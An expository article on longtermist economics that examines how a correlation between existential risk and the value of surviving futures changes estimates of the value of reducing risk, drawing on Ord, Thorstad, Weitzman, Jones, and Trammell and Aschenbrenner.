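# Correlation between existential risk and the value of surviving futures

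## How the value of avoiding extinction is usually calculated

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of the future's value. Philosophers and economists usually estimate the value of making such a catastrophe less likely by combining two quantities, the chance that humanity survives and the value of the future if it does. Most of these estimates treat the two as unrelated. But low-risk futures might tend to be better or worse than high-risk ones, and either pattern would change the value of reducing the risk.

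The usual calculation assumes that learning how risky a future is gives no information about how valuable it is. This is the independence assumption. It favours neither of two opposite pictures. In the first, a rich, fast-changing civilization gives its members long, comfortable lives, but every few decades someone there invents something that could kill everyone, while a poor, static farming civilization has shorter lives and no technology that could end the species. If possible futures mostly looked like these two, safety would go with a worse life. It is just as easy to describe the opposite pair, in which a rich civilization spends its wealth on protecting itself and a poor one is ruined by infighting.

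The calculation uses three terms. The hazard rate, or risk per century, r, is the chance of existential catastrophe in a century given that humanity has survived up to it. Value per century, v, is the moral value that one century realizes if civilization survives it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents history as a curve whose height is the value humanity achieves at each moment. The area under the whole curve is the value of all of history, and v is the area of a slice one century wide. What counts toward v depends on one's theory of value. For someone who adds up well-being, v is the number of people alive multiplied by how well their lives go. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-four chance of saving eight lives has an expected value of two lives.

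### The Simple Model

The simplest calculation values the future at (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of never reaching it. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, follows Ord in calling this the trivial model, and objects that both numbers are poorly understood. R covers all future risk, but can be mistaken for the risk this century. A doesn't account for partial success, such as a civilization that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out.

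Ord's alternative calculates value century by century. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) presented it as a simple and natural model on which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used it to find what else one would have to believe for the value to be vast. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later used it to challenge the whole case for treating existential risk as an overriding priority. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) calls it the Simple Model and credits it to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski, under whose name Sittler's paper also circulates. The model assumes that every century has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe.

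Humanity then gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The expected value of the world is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r,

by the ordinary formula for a geometric series. At r = 20% the world is worth 4v, four centuries' worth of value. At r = 0.1% it is worth 999v. Risk works here like a discount rate, and economists already use it as one: the Stern Review on climate change, as a critic of Thorstad notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, discounted the future by 0.1% a year for the chance that nobody would be around. Compounded, that is about 9.5% per century, and a future worth roughly 9.5v.

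Suppose someone can lower the risk in this century alone. If humanity survives the century, it gains v for the century itself and then faces the same prospect as before, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. An absolute cut of size f, from r to r − f, raises the probability of gaining that total by f, so it is worth fv/r. A proportional cut by the fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, is an absolute cut of fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

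Halving this century's risk is thus worth half a century of value whether it takes the risk from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating the risk for the century is worth only v. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument, written for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, explains that when risk is high, the future is probably short and there is not much to save, while when risk is low, halving it only slightly reduces the probability of extinction. An absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but 0.005v when it is 20%.

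Some people believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by the same date. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad rounds such figures to 20% and calls this outlook existential risk pessimism. His main conclusion is that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk, contrary to what one would expect, because the people most worried about this century usually hold views that imply a short future.

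### Growth and lasting reductions

The constant v seems like the assumption to question, since later centuries may hold more people living better lives. Thorstad considers two ways v could grow.

- If the nth century is worth n times v, a proportional cut of f is worth fv/r.
- If the nth century is worth n² times v, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r².

Growth raises the value of the cut in both cases, but far more for the optimist. At r = 20%, a 10% proportional cut is worth 0.5v under linear growth and 4.5v under quadratic growth. At r = 0.2%, it is worth 50v and 49,950v. Faster growth places more of the value in distant centuries, which a civilization facing a high hazard rate is unlikely to reach. Cubic growth, which one might expect if a civilization settles space in all directions at a fixed speed, follows the same pattern, and the cut is then worth 60.5v to the pessimist.

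This pattern would not hold under exponential growth. Sittler shows that if population grows by a fraction p each century, growth offsets risk when (1 − r)(1 + p) = 1. With r = 10%, about 11% growth per century is enough. Every later century then adds as much to the expected total as the present one, so the total has no limit unless growth stops. Both Sittler and Thorstad think it must stop. Thorstad points out that if income per person grew by 2.1% a year for 110 centuries, it would exceed 10^100 dollars.

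An intervention might instead lower risk permanently, not just for one century. Thorstad finds that cutting risk by the fraction f in every century from now on is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). This value grows without limit as f approaches one, but for realistic cuts it stays modest when r is high: at 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v. It is also hard to think of any action today that would still be reducing extinction risk in a million years.

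### A time of perils

What does most to restore very large values is a change in the path of risk. Under the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives a short dangerous period. Let that period last N centuries, at risk r in each, and let q be the post-peril risk, the risk per century after it has ended. By the reasoning above, the post-peril world is worth v(1 − q)/q; call this amount S. A proportional cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

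fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) S.

The part before the plus sign is value gained during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed v. The rest is the main term. It multiplies the extra chance of getting through this century, fr, by the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous ones, (1 − r)^(N−1), and then by the value of the world on the other side. Take a 10% cut with r = 20%, N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The extra chance is 0.02, the one remaining dangerous century reduces it to 0.016, and the post-peril world is worth 999v. The cut is worth 16v. (A sentence in Thorstad's preprint gives 160 centuries for this case, but that number belongs to a post-peril risk of 0.01%.)

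Thorstad computes the value of the same 10% cut for longer periods and other levels of post-peril risk:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the risk after it has to be extremely low. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would bring about both, and he leaves open whether advanced artificial intelligence might.

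His time-of-perils formula also shows that high risk does not always lower the value of reducing it. In the Simple Model, r is both the risk somebody can cut today and the risk in later centuries. The time-of-perils formula separates the two. For a proportional cut, the factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, which is 50% for a perilous period of two centuries. With N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if present risk is 2%, and 16v if it is 20%. Pessimism about the present can therefore strengthen the case for proportional reductions, although pessimism about later centuries weakens it.

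In a passage that Thorstad quotes in the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that the hypothesis matters even if we give it only some non-negligible credence, since a 1% chance of enormous stakes already makes the expected stakes enormous. If the most favourable cell in the table, 160v, has a probability of 1%, it contributes 1.6v to the expected value of the cut, while the Simple Model, with all the remaining probability, contributes 0.1v. Thorstad and his critics mainly disagree about whether 1% is a reasonable credence. But if Chappell is right, nearly all the expected value comes from futures that turn out very safe, so it is important to know what those futures are like.

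### Where the independence assumption enters

None of these formulas includes a correlation between risk and the value of a surviving century, because v is the same whatever r is. In the Simple Model, a world at 20% risk has a shorter expected future than a world at 0.1% risk, but each century it survives is worth the same. The growth variants let value depend on the date but not on risk, so the tenth century is worth ten times v in both a safe world and a dangerous one. The time-of-perils formula gives a century the same value before and after the danger has passed, whatever humanity had to do or give up to become safe.

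Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at any level of risk only if v, the value of a century, does not vary with the level of risk. Suppose that a century is worth ten units in the rich and dangerous civilization described at the beginning, and one unit in the poor and safe one. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both, which is five units in the first and half a unit in the second. The level of risk is therefore evidence about the value of reducing it.

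Sittler is unusually explicit about assuming independence. He writes the expected value of the future as a sum over time of the product of three factors: the probability of surviving to a date, the expected population at that date and the expected quality of life. He says that multiplying these factors requires them to be independent. He calls complete independence between survival and population "obviously unrealistic", but finds it a fair approximation in most cases, with space settlement as the clear exception. He also expects population and quality of life to be correlated, since advanced technology could raise both. He warns that dropping the independence assumptions would make the model too complicated to solve on paper.

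Ord and Thorstad keep their models simple on purpose, so that readers can see which assumption produces which result, and Thorstad calls the starting assumptions restrictive. *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report by the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends the same framework to twenty combinations of risk and value growth, including risk that falls exponentially and value that levels off. The expected value of reducing risk is finite in all twenty and vast only in some. Trying many combinations does not show which kinds of risk and value growth tend to occur together.

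### Three questions about safety and value

"Are safer futures better?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them may be wrong for another.

Within a single future, the relationship between safety and value can change over time. A civilization might grow richer and more dangerous for three hundred years, then spend its wealth on safety and grow both richer and safer.

A different question is whether, across possible futures, those with lower existential risk tend to have higher value per century. The comparison includes both surviving futures, in which no existential catastrophe occurs over the period considered, and futures that are cut short. The safety-value correlation is positive if safer futures tend to be better and negative if they tend to be worse. Its sign can differ from that of the relationship between safety and value over time. Suppose that in one possible future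 value per century rises from 10 to 20 while risk falls from 20% to 10%, and that in another value rises from 1 to 2 while risk falls from 2% to 1%. Each future gets better as it gets safer, but the better future is ten times as dangerous as the other at every date.

The Simple Model assigns the same value, v/r, to all surviving worlds, including rescued worlds, which would have suffered an existential catastrophe without a particular intervention. But suppose a civilization survives an engineered plague only because a few people had stockpiled a vaccine. Somebody in that civilization still built the plague, and hardly anyone prepared for it, so its later centuries may be less safe and less good than those of a civilization that never needed the vaccine.

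## What changes when risk and value vary together

Suppose that several worlds are possible and nobody knows which one is actual. Each has its own chance of survival, S, and its own value if civilization survives, V. (From here on, S stands for survival, not for the value of the post-peril world.) E[S] and E[V] are the averages of these quantities over all the worlds, weighted by how probable each world is. The expected value of the future is then

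E[SV] = E[S]E[V] + Cov(S,V).

E[SV] is the average across worlds of survival multiplied by value. The usual calculation instead multiplies average survival by average value, which gives E[S]E[V]. The difference, E[SV] − E[S]E[V], is the covariance, Cov(S,V). It equals the average across worlds of the amount by which a world's chance of survival exceeds the mean, multiplied by the amount by which its value exceeds the mean. The covariance is positive if worlds that are more likely to survive tend to be better, negative if they tend to be worse, and zero if the independence assumption holds.

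Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One has a 90% chance of survival and is worth 10 if it survives, and the other has a 50% chance and is worth 2. The average chance of survival is 70% and the average value is 6, so the usual calculation, which multiplies these averages, gives 4.2. But the worlds' expected values are 9 and 1, which average 5. The difference of 0.8 is the covariance between the chance of survival and the value. If the safer world is instead worth 2 and the other 10, the covariance is −0.8 and the expected value is 3.4.

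How far a correlation can move the estimate depends on how much the worlds differ. Let ρ be the correlation coefficient of S and V, which runs from −1 to 1, and let c be the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its average. Then

E[SV] = E[S]E[V] × (1 + ρ × c(S) × c(V)).

In the example, c(S) is 0.29 and c(V) is 0.67, so even a perfect correlation changes the estimate by only 19%. The correction will often be this small over one century, because the chance of survival can't vary much if it is fairly high in every plausible world. Over thousands of centuries, small differences in risk compound into enormous differences in survival, and the correction can be nearly as large as the estimate.

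### Surviving and Flourishing

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (William MacAskill and Philip Trammell, Forethought, 2025) models the value of the future as the product of Surviving and Flourishing, with no covariance term. Surviving is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we survive.

MacAskill and Trammell divide the future into cases. If a catastrophe happens this century, the future is worth approximately nothing. (Their threshold for "approximately nothing" is a tenth of a percentage point, on a scale where the best feasible future counts as 100%.) If civilization survives this century but perishes later, that case also adds almost nothing, provided that almost all the value lies in the very distant future. The expected value of the future is therefore approximately the chance of surviving this century,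 times the chance of surviving the later centuries given that, times the average value of the futures that survive both. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can affect the second factor and that it is the same for every action under comparison, so they leave it out.

The covariance has not gone away. It is inside Flourishing, because the average value among survivors is

E[V | survival] = E[V] + Cov(S,V)/E[S].

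Multiplying this by E[S] gives E[SV]. In the example above, the safer world accounts for 90 of every 140 survivals, so the average value among survivors is 7.14 rather than 6. Multiplying 7.14 by E[S], which is 70%, gives 5.

The product is therefore exact only if Flourishing is the average value of surviving futures. Using the average over all the worlds one considers possible assumes again that survival and value are independent. This is an easy mistake to make. Forethought illustrates the model with a well-run and a badly-run world, and gives 10% as the unconditional expectation of Flourishing. That figure is the average over both worlds, while the average over surviving futures is about 12%.

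In this model, survivors are civilizations that last about a billion years. If possible worlds differ in their hazard rates, very few of the dangerous ones will have a civilization that lasts that long.

### Why low-risk worlds dominate the far future

If two possible worlds are equally likely at the start, but one has a risk of 1% per century and the other a risk of 0.01%, the riskier world becomes much more likely than the safer one to have ended as time passes. The safer world therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining probability of survival.

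| Centuries elapsed | Survival at 1% | Survival at 0.01% | Safer world's share of surviving probability | Average risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.505% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% | 52.5% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 73% | 0.28% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95.1% | 99.3% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% | 99.995% | 0.01% |

Neither world becomes any safer. The average risk falls because the dangerous world drops out of the average.

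Averaging the two rates at the start and applying the result forever is therefore a mistake. A constant risk of 0.505% per century gives civilization a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and an expected future of 197 centuries. The correct figures for the two-world case are 45% and 5,049 centuries, and the safer world accounts for 99% of the expected centuries.

Economists know this result from a problem about interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value a payoff centuries away when nobody knows how productive capital will be by then. Each scenario has its own discount factor, which is today's value of a dollar at a later date. Weitzman argued for averaging these factors rather than the interest rates. The effective rate is then an average of the scenarios' rates, with each scenario weighted by its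 probability times its discount factor. The discount factor shrinks fastest where the rate is high, so high-rate scenarios lose weight over time and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. If the rate in each scenario is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates.

For interest rates, the decision to average the factors is open to challenge. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if one averages what a project will be worth at the end, and not what it is worth today, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. (Most economists who took part in the ensuing debate still accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons.) 

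When the discount rate is a hazard rate, the discount factor is the probability of surviving to a given date, and averaging it over the possible worlds gives the overall probability of survival. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this idea to someone waiting for a reward that may never arrive. If the hazard rate is constant and known, they should discount the reward exponentially. If it is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls as the delay gets longer, and experimental subjects also tend to discount this way.

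The chance of long-term survival depends heavily on the annual extinction rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that at the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be correct, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

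A small credence in a very safe future can decide a comparison between causes. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health with spending it on reducing existential risk. The result depends partly on r, the yearly rate of events that would cancel the effect of the risk reduction, such as a later catastrophe or the arrival of another civilization that would have replaced humanity anyway. If humanity settles space, and on cautious assumptions about everything else, risk reduction does more good than public health when r is below about 0.0135% a year. Tarsney then assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and, if settlement happens, one in a thousand to r being one in a million or less. This combination has a probability of one in a million, which is enough to make risk reduction about 47 times as valuable as public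 health.

Tarsney notes that an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one, because survival to a later date is evidence that the rate is low. His calculation also requires safer futures to be no worse than others, and he thinks it natural that they would be better. If a settled star were worth only a fiftieth as much in safer futures, his calculation would no longer be enough to put risk reduction ahead.

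All of this depends on differences in risk persisting. Suppose each century had an equal chance of a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk, regardless of what came before. Surviving would then be no evidence about the risk in later centuries, and the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would be 0.6%. Weitzman similarly notes that if interest rates drift back to a common average very slowly, his result holds for a long time but not forever.

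There are reasons to expect the level of risk to persist somewhat from one century to the next. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that some suspected dangers may not exist at all. Superintelligent AI, for example, might be impossible, in which case it would pose no risk in any century. Sittler argues that if a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, produce most of the risk, a civilization that has lasted a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. But if technology keeps producing new and unrelated dangers, its long survival is less reassuring.

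### How much the pairing of risk and value can matter

Weitzman assumes that the payoff of an investment is uncorrelated with which scenario occurs. In a footnote he says that dropping this assumption would complicate the mathematics but not change the basic point. He is right about the effective discount rate, which still falls to the lowest rate as long as the payoff in the lowest-rate scenario is positive. But the value of the far future is then proportional to the payoff in that scenario, which can differ greatly from the average payoff over all scenarios.

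This example applies Thorstad's time-of-perils formula to invented numbers. Risk is 20% in this century and the next, then falls to either 1% or 0.01% per century, with equal probability. As before, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 0.016 to the chance of reaching the post-peril period. That period lasts an expected 99 centuries in the riskier world and 9,999 in the safer one. Let v be the average value of a century across the two worlds.

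| | A century in the safer world | A century in the riskier world | Expected value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value independent of risk | v | v | 81v |
| Safer world worse | 0.1v | 1.9v | 9.5v |
| Safer world better | 1.9v | 0.1v | 152v |

If a century is worth v in both worlds, the cut is worth 160v in the safer world and 1.6v in the riskier one, for an average of 81v. In the second row these values become 16v and 3.1v, and in the third row 304v and 0.2v. The average risk, the average value of a century and the expected length of the future are the same in all three rows. Only the pairing of risk with value differs, yet the cut is worth 16 times as much on average in the third row as in the second.

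The safer world supplies 99% of the expected centuries, so the estimate depends mostly on the value of a century there. If a century were worth slightly less than −0.02v in the safer world and slightly more than 2.02v in the riskier one, the average would still be v, but the cut would have negative expected value.

Correlation can also raise the value of the cut in risk, but equal odds limit how much it can add. If no world has negative value, each century in the safer world can be worth at most 2v without raising the average, so the cut can be worth at most about 160v. The limit is higher when the safer world is less likely. If its probability is 1%, each of its centuries could be worth up to 100v without changing the average.

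In this example, value is correlated with post-peril risk. A correlation with present risk works differently. Suppose that post-peril risk is certainly 0.01%, but risk during the two perilous centuries is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The cut is worth 150v if value and risk are independent, 96v if a century is worth 1.9v in the safer world and 0.1v in the riskier one, and 204v if these values are swapped. A positive correlation between safety and value now lowers the value of the cut, because removing a tenth of the risk prevents more catastrophes where the risk is higher. The effect is also much smaller. The chance of reaching the post-peril period rises by 0.009 in the safer world and 0.021 in the riskier one, a factor of just over two, whereas the post-peril periods in the main example differ in length by a factor of about a hundred.

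### When the correlation makes no difference

In the Simple Model, cutting risk by a fraction f is worth fv at any level of risk, so the expected value of the cut is f times the average of v, however risk and v are correlated.

An absolute cut in risk of size f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk, so its average value depends on how risk and value are paired. Suppose the rich, dangerous civilization and the poor, safe one are equally likely, with centuries worth ten units and one unit and risks of 20% and 2%. Halving the risk is worth 2.75 units on average, and would be worth the same if the risks were swapped. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a unit in both civilizations. If the risks were swapped, that cut would be worth five units in the rich civilization and 0.05 in the poor one, or about 2.5 on average.

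It therefore matters which kind of cut is more realistic. Sittler, following Ord, thinks proportional cuts are, since each percentage point of risk becomes harder to remove when few remain. If that and the Simple Model are both right, estimates of the value of a temporary cut can ignore the correlation, provided that the same effort also removes the same fraction of risk in every world. All three conditions are demanding. For example, if efforts to reduce risk work better in well-governed worlds, and those worlds are also better to live in, then f and v covary.

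The correlation between risk and value can affect the value of the future even when it doesn't affect the value of a cut in risk. In the Simple Model, the whole future is worth v(1 − r)/r, which depends on risk and value together. The value of a proportional cut also depends on both if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, or if the cut lasts for more than a century.

In each of these cases, an action's value in a given world is v multiplied by a function of risk, g(r). Its expected value is E[g(r)]E[v] + Cov(g(r), v). The correlation between risk and value makes no difference if either v or g(r) is the same in every world, as g(r) is for a temporary proportional cut in the Simple Model.

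The independence assumption can give the wrong value for reducing risk even when risk and value are uncorrelated. Suppose three equally likely worlds have risks of 0.1%, 1% and 1.9% per century, and each century is worth 0.5, 2 and 0.5 respectively. The correlation between risk and value is exactly zero. Yet an absolute cut in risk is worth 37% less than the independence assumption implies, because the expected length of the future, 1/r centuries, is far greater in the safest world than in the other two, and that world's centuries are worth less than average. A correlation coefficient weights equal differences in risk equally, but raising risk from 0.1% to 1% shortens the expected future much more than raising it from 1% to 1.9%.

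### Causal links and common causes

Safety and value can be correlated because one affects the other. A civilization might make itself safe by watching everybody all the time, which might make their lives worse. Or the two might have a common cause, as when competent institutions both prevent catastrophes and make life better.

A common cause can also make safer futures less valuable. In Forethought's AI example, the cause is how much a computer could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as good as possible, which nobody knows. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous more quickly, which raises the risk of a takeover, but a surviving civilization could also produce more value with the same computers. Preventing a takeover wouldn't reduce that value, because it doesn't change how good algorithms can be. Still, a high risk of takeover would be some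 evidence that a surviving future is worth more. Because it isn't clear how strongly the potential of algorithms affects either risk or value, Forethought gives this argument less weight than the opposite one, that a world close to catastrophe is probably badly run.

If an action lowers risk without changing v in any world, its expected value depends only on the joint distribution of risk and v, whatever caused the correlation. But many ways of lowering risk also change v. To choose between them, one has to know how each would change v, which can't be inferred from the correlation alone.

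In the earlier case, each century is worth 0.1v in the safer world and 1.9v in the riskier one. Making the riskier civilization as safe as the other after the perilous period would lower its risk from 1% to 0.01% per century. Before the change, its post-peril future is worth 188v. If the correlation comes from a common cause that the change leaves alone, each century is still worth 1.9v, and the future is now worth about 19,000v. If safety itself makes the centuries worse, each is worth only 0.1v, and the future is worth about 1,000v. That is still an improvement, because the civilization lasts a hundred times as long. The change would fail to improve the future only if safety reduced the value of each century by about 99%.

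The distinction also matters when safer worlds are better. Suppose bad government makes the riskier civilization both dangerous and unpleasant, so that each of its centuries is worth 0.1v. A technical safeguard that lowers its risk to 0.01% leaves it badly governed, with a future worth about 1,000v. A reform that gives it the other civilization's government, and with it the same safety and quality of life, makes its future worth about 19,000v. Someone who counted only the reduction in risk would value the safeguard and the reform equally.

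## Economic growth as a source of both value and danger

Economic growth makes people richer, but the technology behind it has also given them nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. Whether the richest futures are also the safest depends on whether growth eventually reduces the danger.

Growth can make up for a lot of risk. This table gives the value of the whole future in the Simple Model and in the two variants with growth:

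| | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth v | 99v | 9,999v |
| The nth century is worth n times v | 9,900v | about 100 million v |
| The nth century is worth n² times v | about 1.97 million v | about 2 trillion v |

A future with linear growth and 1% risk is worth almost as much as a static future with a hundredth of the risk. A future with quadratic growth and the same 1% risk is worth nearly 200 times as much as that static future.

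A static civilization might be as safe as the right-hand column assumes if it never invented anything dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.0115% per century. The estimate is based on past natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. But a civilization that already has nuclear weapons can't return to that low a level of risk just by stopping growth.

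### Growth as Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones compares innovation to Russian roulette because nearly every new idea raises consumption, but there is a tiny chance that the next one will kill a great many people. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he concludes that the best growth rate for a society under these conditions may be far below the feasible rate, and sometimes zero.

Jones (2010) gives the simplest form of the argument in an early draft. People live for up to two periods and choose a growth rate g. They consume c in the first period and, if they survive, c(1 + g) in the second. Faster growth is more dangerous, so they survive to the second period with probability e^(−δg), where δ measures how deadly growth is. The deaths can be independent, as with a harmful drug, or simultaneous, as in an extinction.

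The best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number γ, where the benefit of one more dollar to someone whose consumption is c is proportional to c^(−γ). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. If γ is 2, doubling it does half as much good for someone who is already twice as rich.

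When γ is below 1, people in Jones's model never stop choosing growth. If the risk is extinction, the economy grows exponentially until the catastrophe, which happens with probability one. When γ is 1 or more, growth slows to zero because people eventually consume so much that they would rather live longer than consume more. A civilization that lasts that long survives indefinitely.

The reckless societies in this model are richer than the safe ones, but it is less clear that their futures are much more valuable. If γ is 2 and δ is 0.1, for example, growth in the static civilization stops when a period of life is worth only about 9% less than the most it could be worth at any level of consumption. Jones also builds a more detailed model in which scientists can work on life-saving ideas instead of consumption. In that model, consumption never stops growing, though concern for safety might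 slow its growth from, say, 4% a year to 1%.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks the same question about artificial intelligence. Markus Academy's (2023) notes on one of Jones's talks summarize a version in which a planner chooses how many years to use AI. More years of use raise both consumption and the probability of extinction. The planner maximizes the product of the probability of survival and the utility of consumption.

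The Digital Speaker's blog post *AI* reports that if AI produced 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 40 years of growth and a fiftyfold increase in income. The planner's problem gives roughly the same numbers. With 10% growth and 1% risk, the planner should stop as soon as a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start and γ is 1, it reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of having survived is 67%.

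If γ is 2, however, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. Even infinite consumption would then raise the value of life by only a sixth, so no amount of wealth could justify a chance of extinction above one in seven. The planner's willingness to accept risk depends mostly on the assumed value of γ.

According to *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they might justify more risk. This argument applies better to people alive now than to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

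### Passing through dangerous technology faster

In Jones's simple model, a society that stops growing is perfectly safe. The economist Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner think this is the wrong starting point for a civilization that already has dangerous technology. They begin with state risk, the risk of being at a given level of technology, and later add transition risk, the risk of moving to a new level.

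Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is never quite zero. The area under a plot of the hazard rate against time is the cumulative risk, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e raised to minus that area. An area of 0.4, for instance, means a 67% chance of permanent survival. If the area is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so permanent survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

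Each level of technology adds to the area under the hazard curve in proportion to the hazard rate at that level and the time civilization spends there. If civilization moved through every level twice as fast, the area would halve. An area of 0.4, for example, would shrink to 0.2, and the chance of survival would rise from 67% to 82%. People living through the acceleration might think it had made them less safe, since the dangerous technologies would arrive sooner.

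A reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that faster growth helps if the peak of the risk curve is high enough. In this model, faster growth helps however high the peak is, because civilization has to cross it, and a higher peak means there is more to gain from crossing quickly. The reader would be right if people could stop before the peak, or could use the extra time from slower growth to lower it.

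If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, the area under the hazard curve is infinite. A temporary acceleration can't make it finite, but a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t and the area is infinite, but if technology grows like t², the hazard rate falls like 1/t² and the area is finite.

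Stagnation has the opposite effect, because it fixes the hazard rate at some positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Risk might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

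Permanent survival is a strict standard. A civilization whose risk stayed at 0.01% per century would last a million years on average, and in the Simple Model its future would be worth 9,999v, yet its chance of surviving permanently would be zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when permanent survival is impossible, faster growth can shorten civilization's expected life.

The argument also assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which the hazard rate is Ax, where A is technology and x stands for dangers that shrink with time however fast technology advances, perhaps because institutions slowly improve. Suppose x is (1 + t)^(−2). If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is 13.5%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly,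 so cumulative risk is infinite and the acceleration has made catastrophe certain.

Even if A stayed at 1, the outcome would be better than either of these, with a cumulative risk of 1 and a 37% chance of survival. Stopping technological progress is fatal only if safety stops improving too.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore introduce a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The level of technology A, which grows at a constant rate g, sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume

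C = Ax,

where the planner chooses x between zero and one. A lower x might mean bans on dangerous methods of production, or spending on services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to

A^α x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Because α is positive, technology makes the world more dangerous if x doesn't change. Because β is greater than 1, efforts to improve safety have diminishing returns.

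Because β is required to exceed α, people can use economic growth to become safer without consuming less. Since x = C/A, the hazard rate is also proportional to C^β/A^(β−α), so it would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all their new productive capacity into safety. If β were no larger than α, the hazard rate wouldn't fall unless consumption shrank towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

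The planner discounts the future and needn't care much about anyone living thousands of years from now. At first people are poor and extra consumption does them a lot of good, so the planner leaves x at one, giving up no consumption for safety. The hazard rate then rises at α times the rate of technological growth. Eventually it becomes worth giving up some consumption to reduce the risk. From then on, the planner keeps the benefit of consuming slightly more equal to the expected loss from the extra risk. That loss is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilization's future.

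The benefit of a 1% increase in consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ). If γ is greater than 1, this benefit shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a fixed upper limit. The planner therefore tolerates less and less risk. With γ at 1.5, for example, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard rate the planner will accept.

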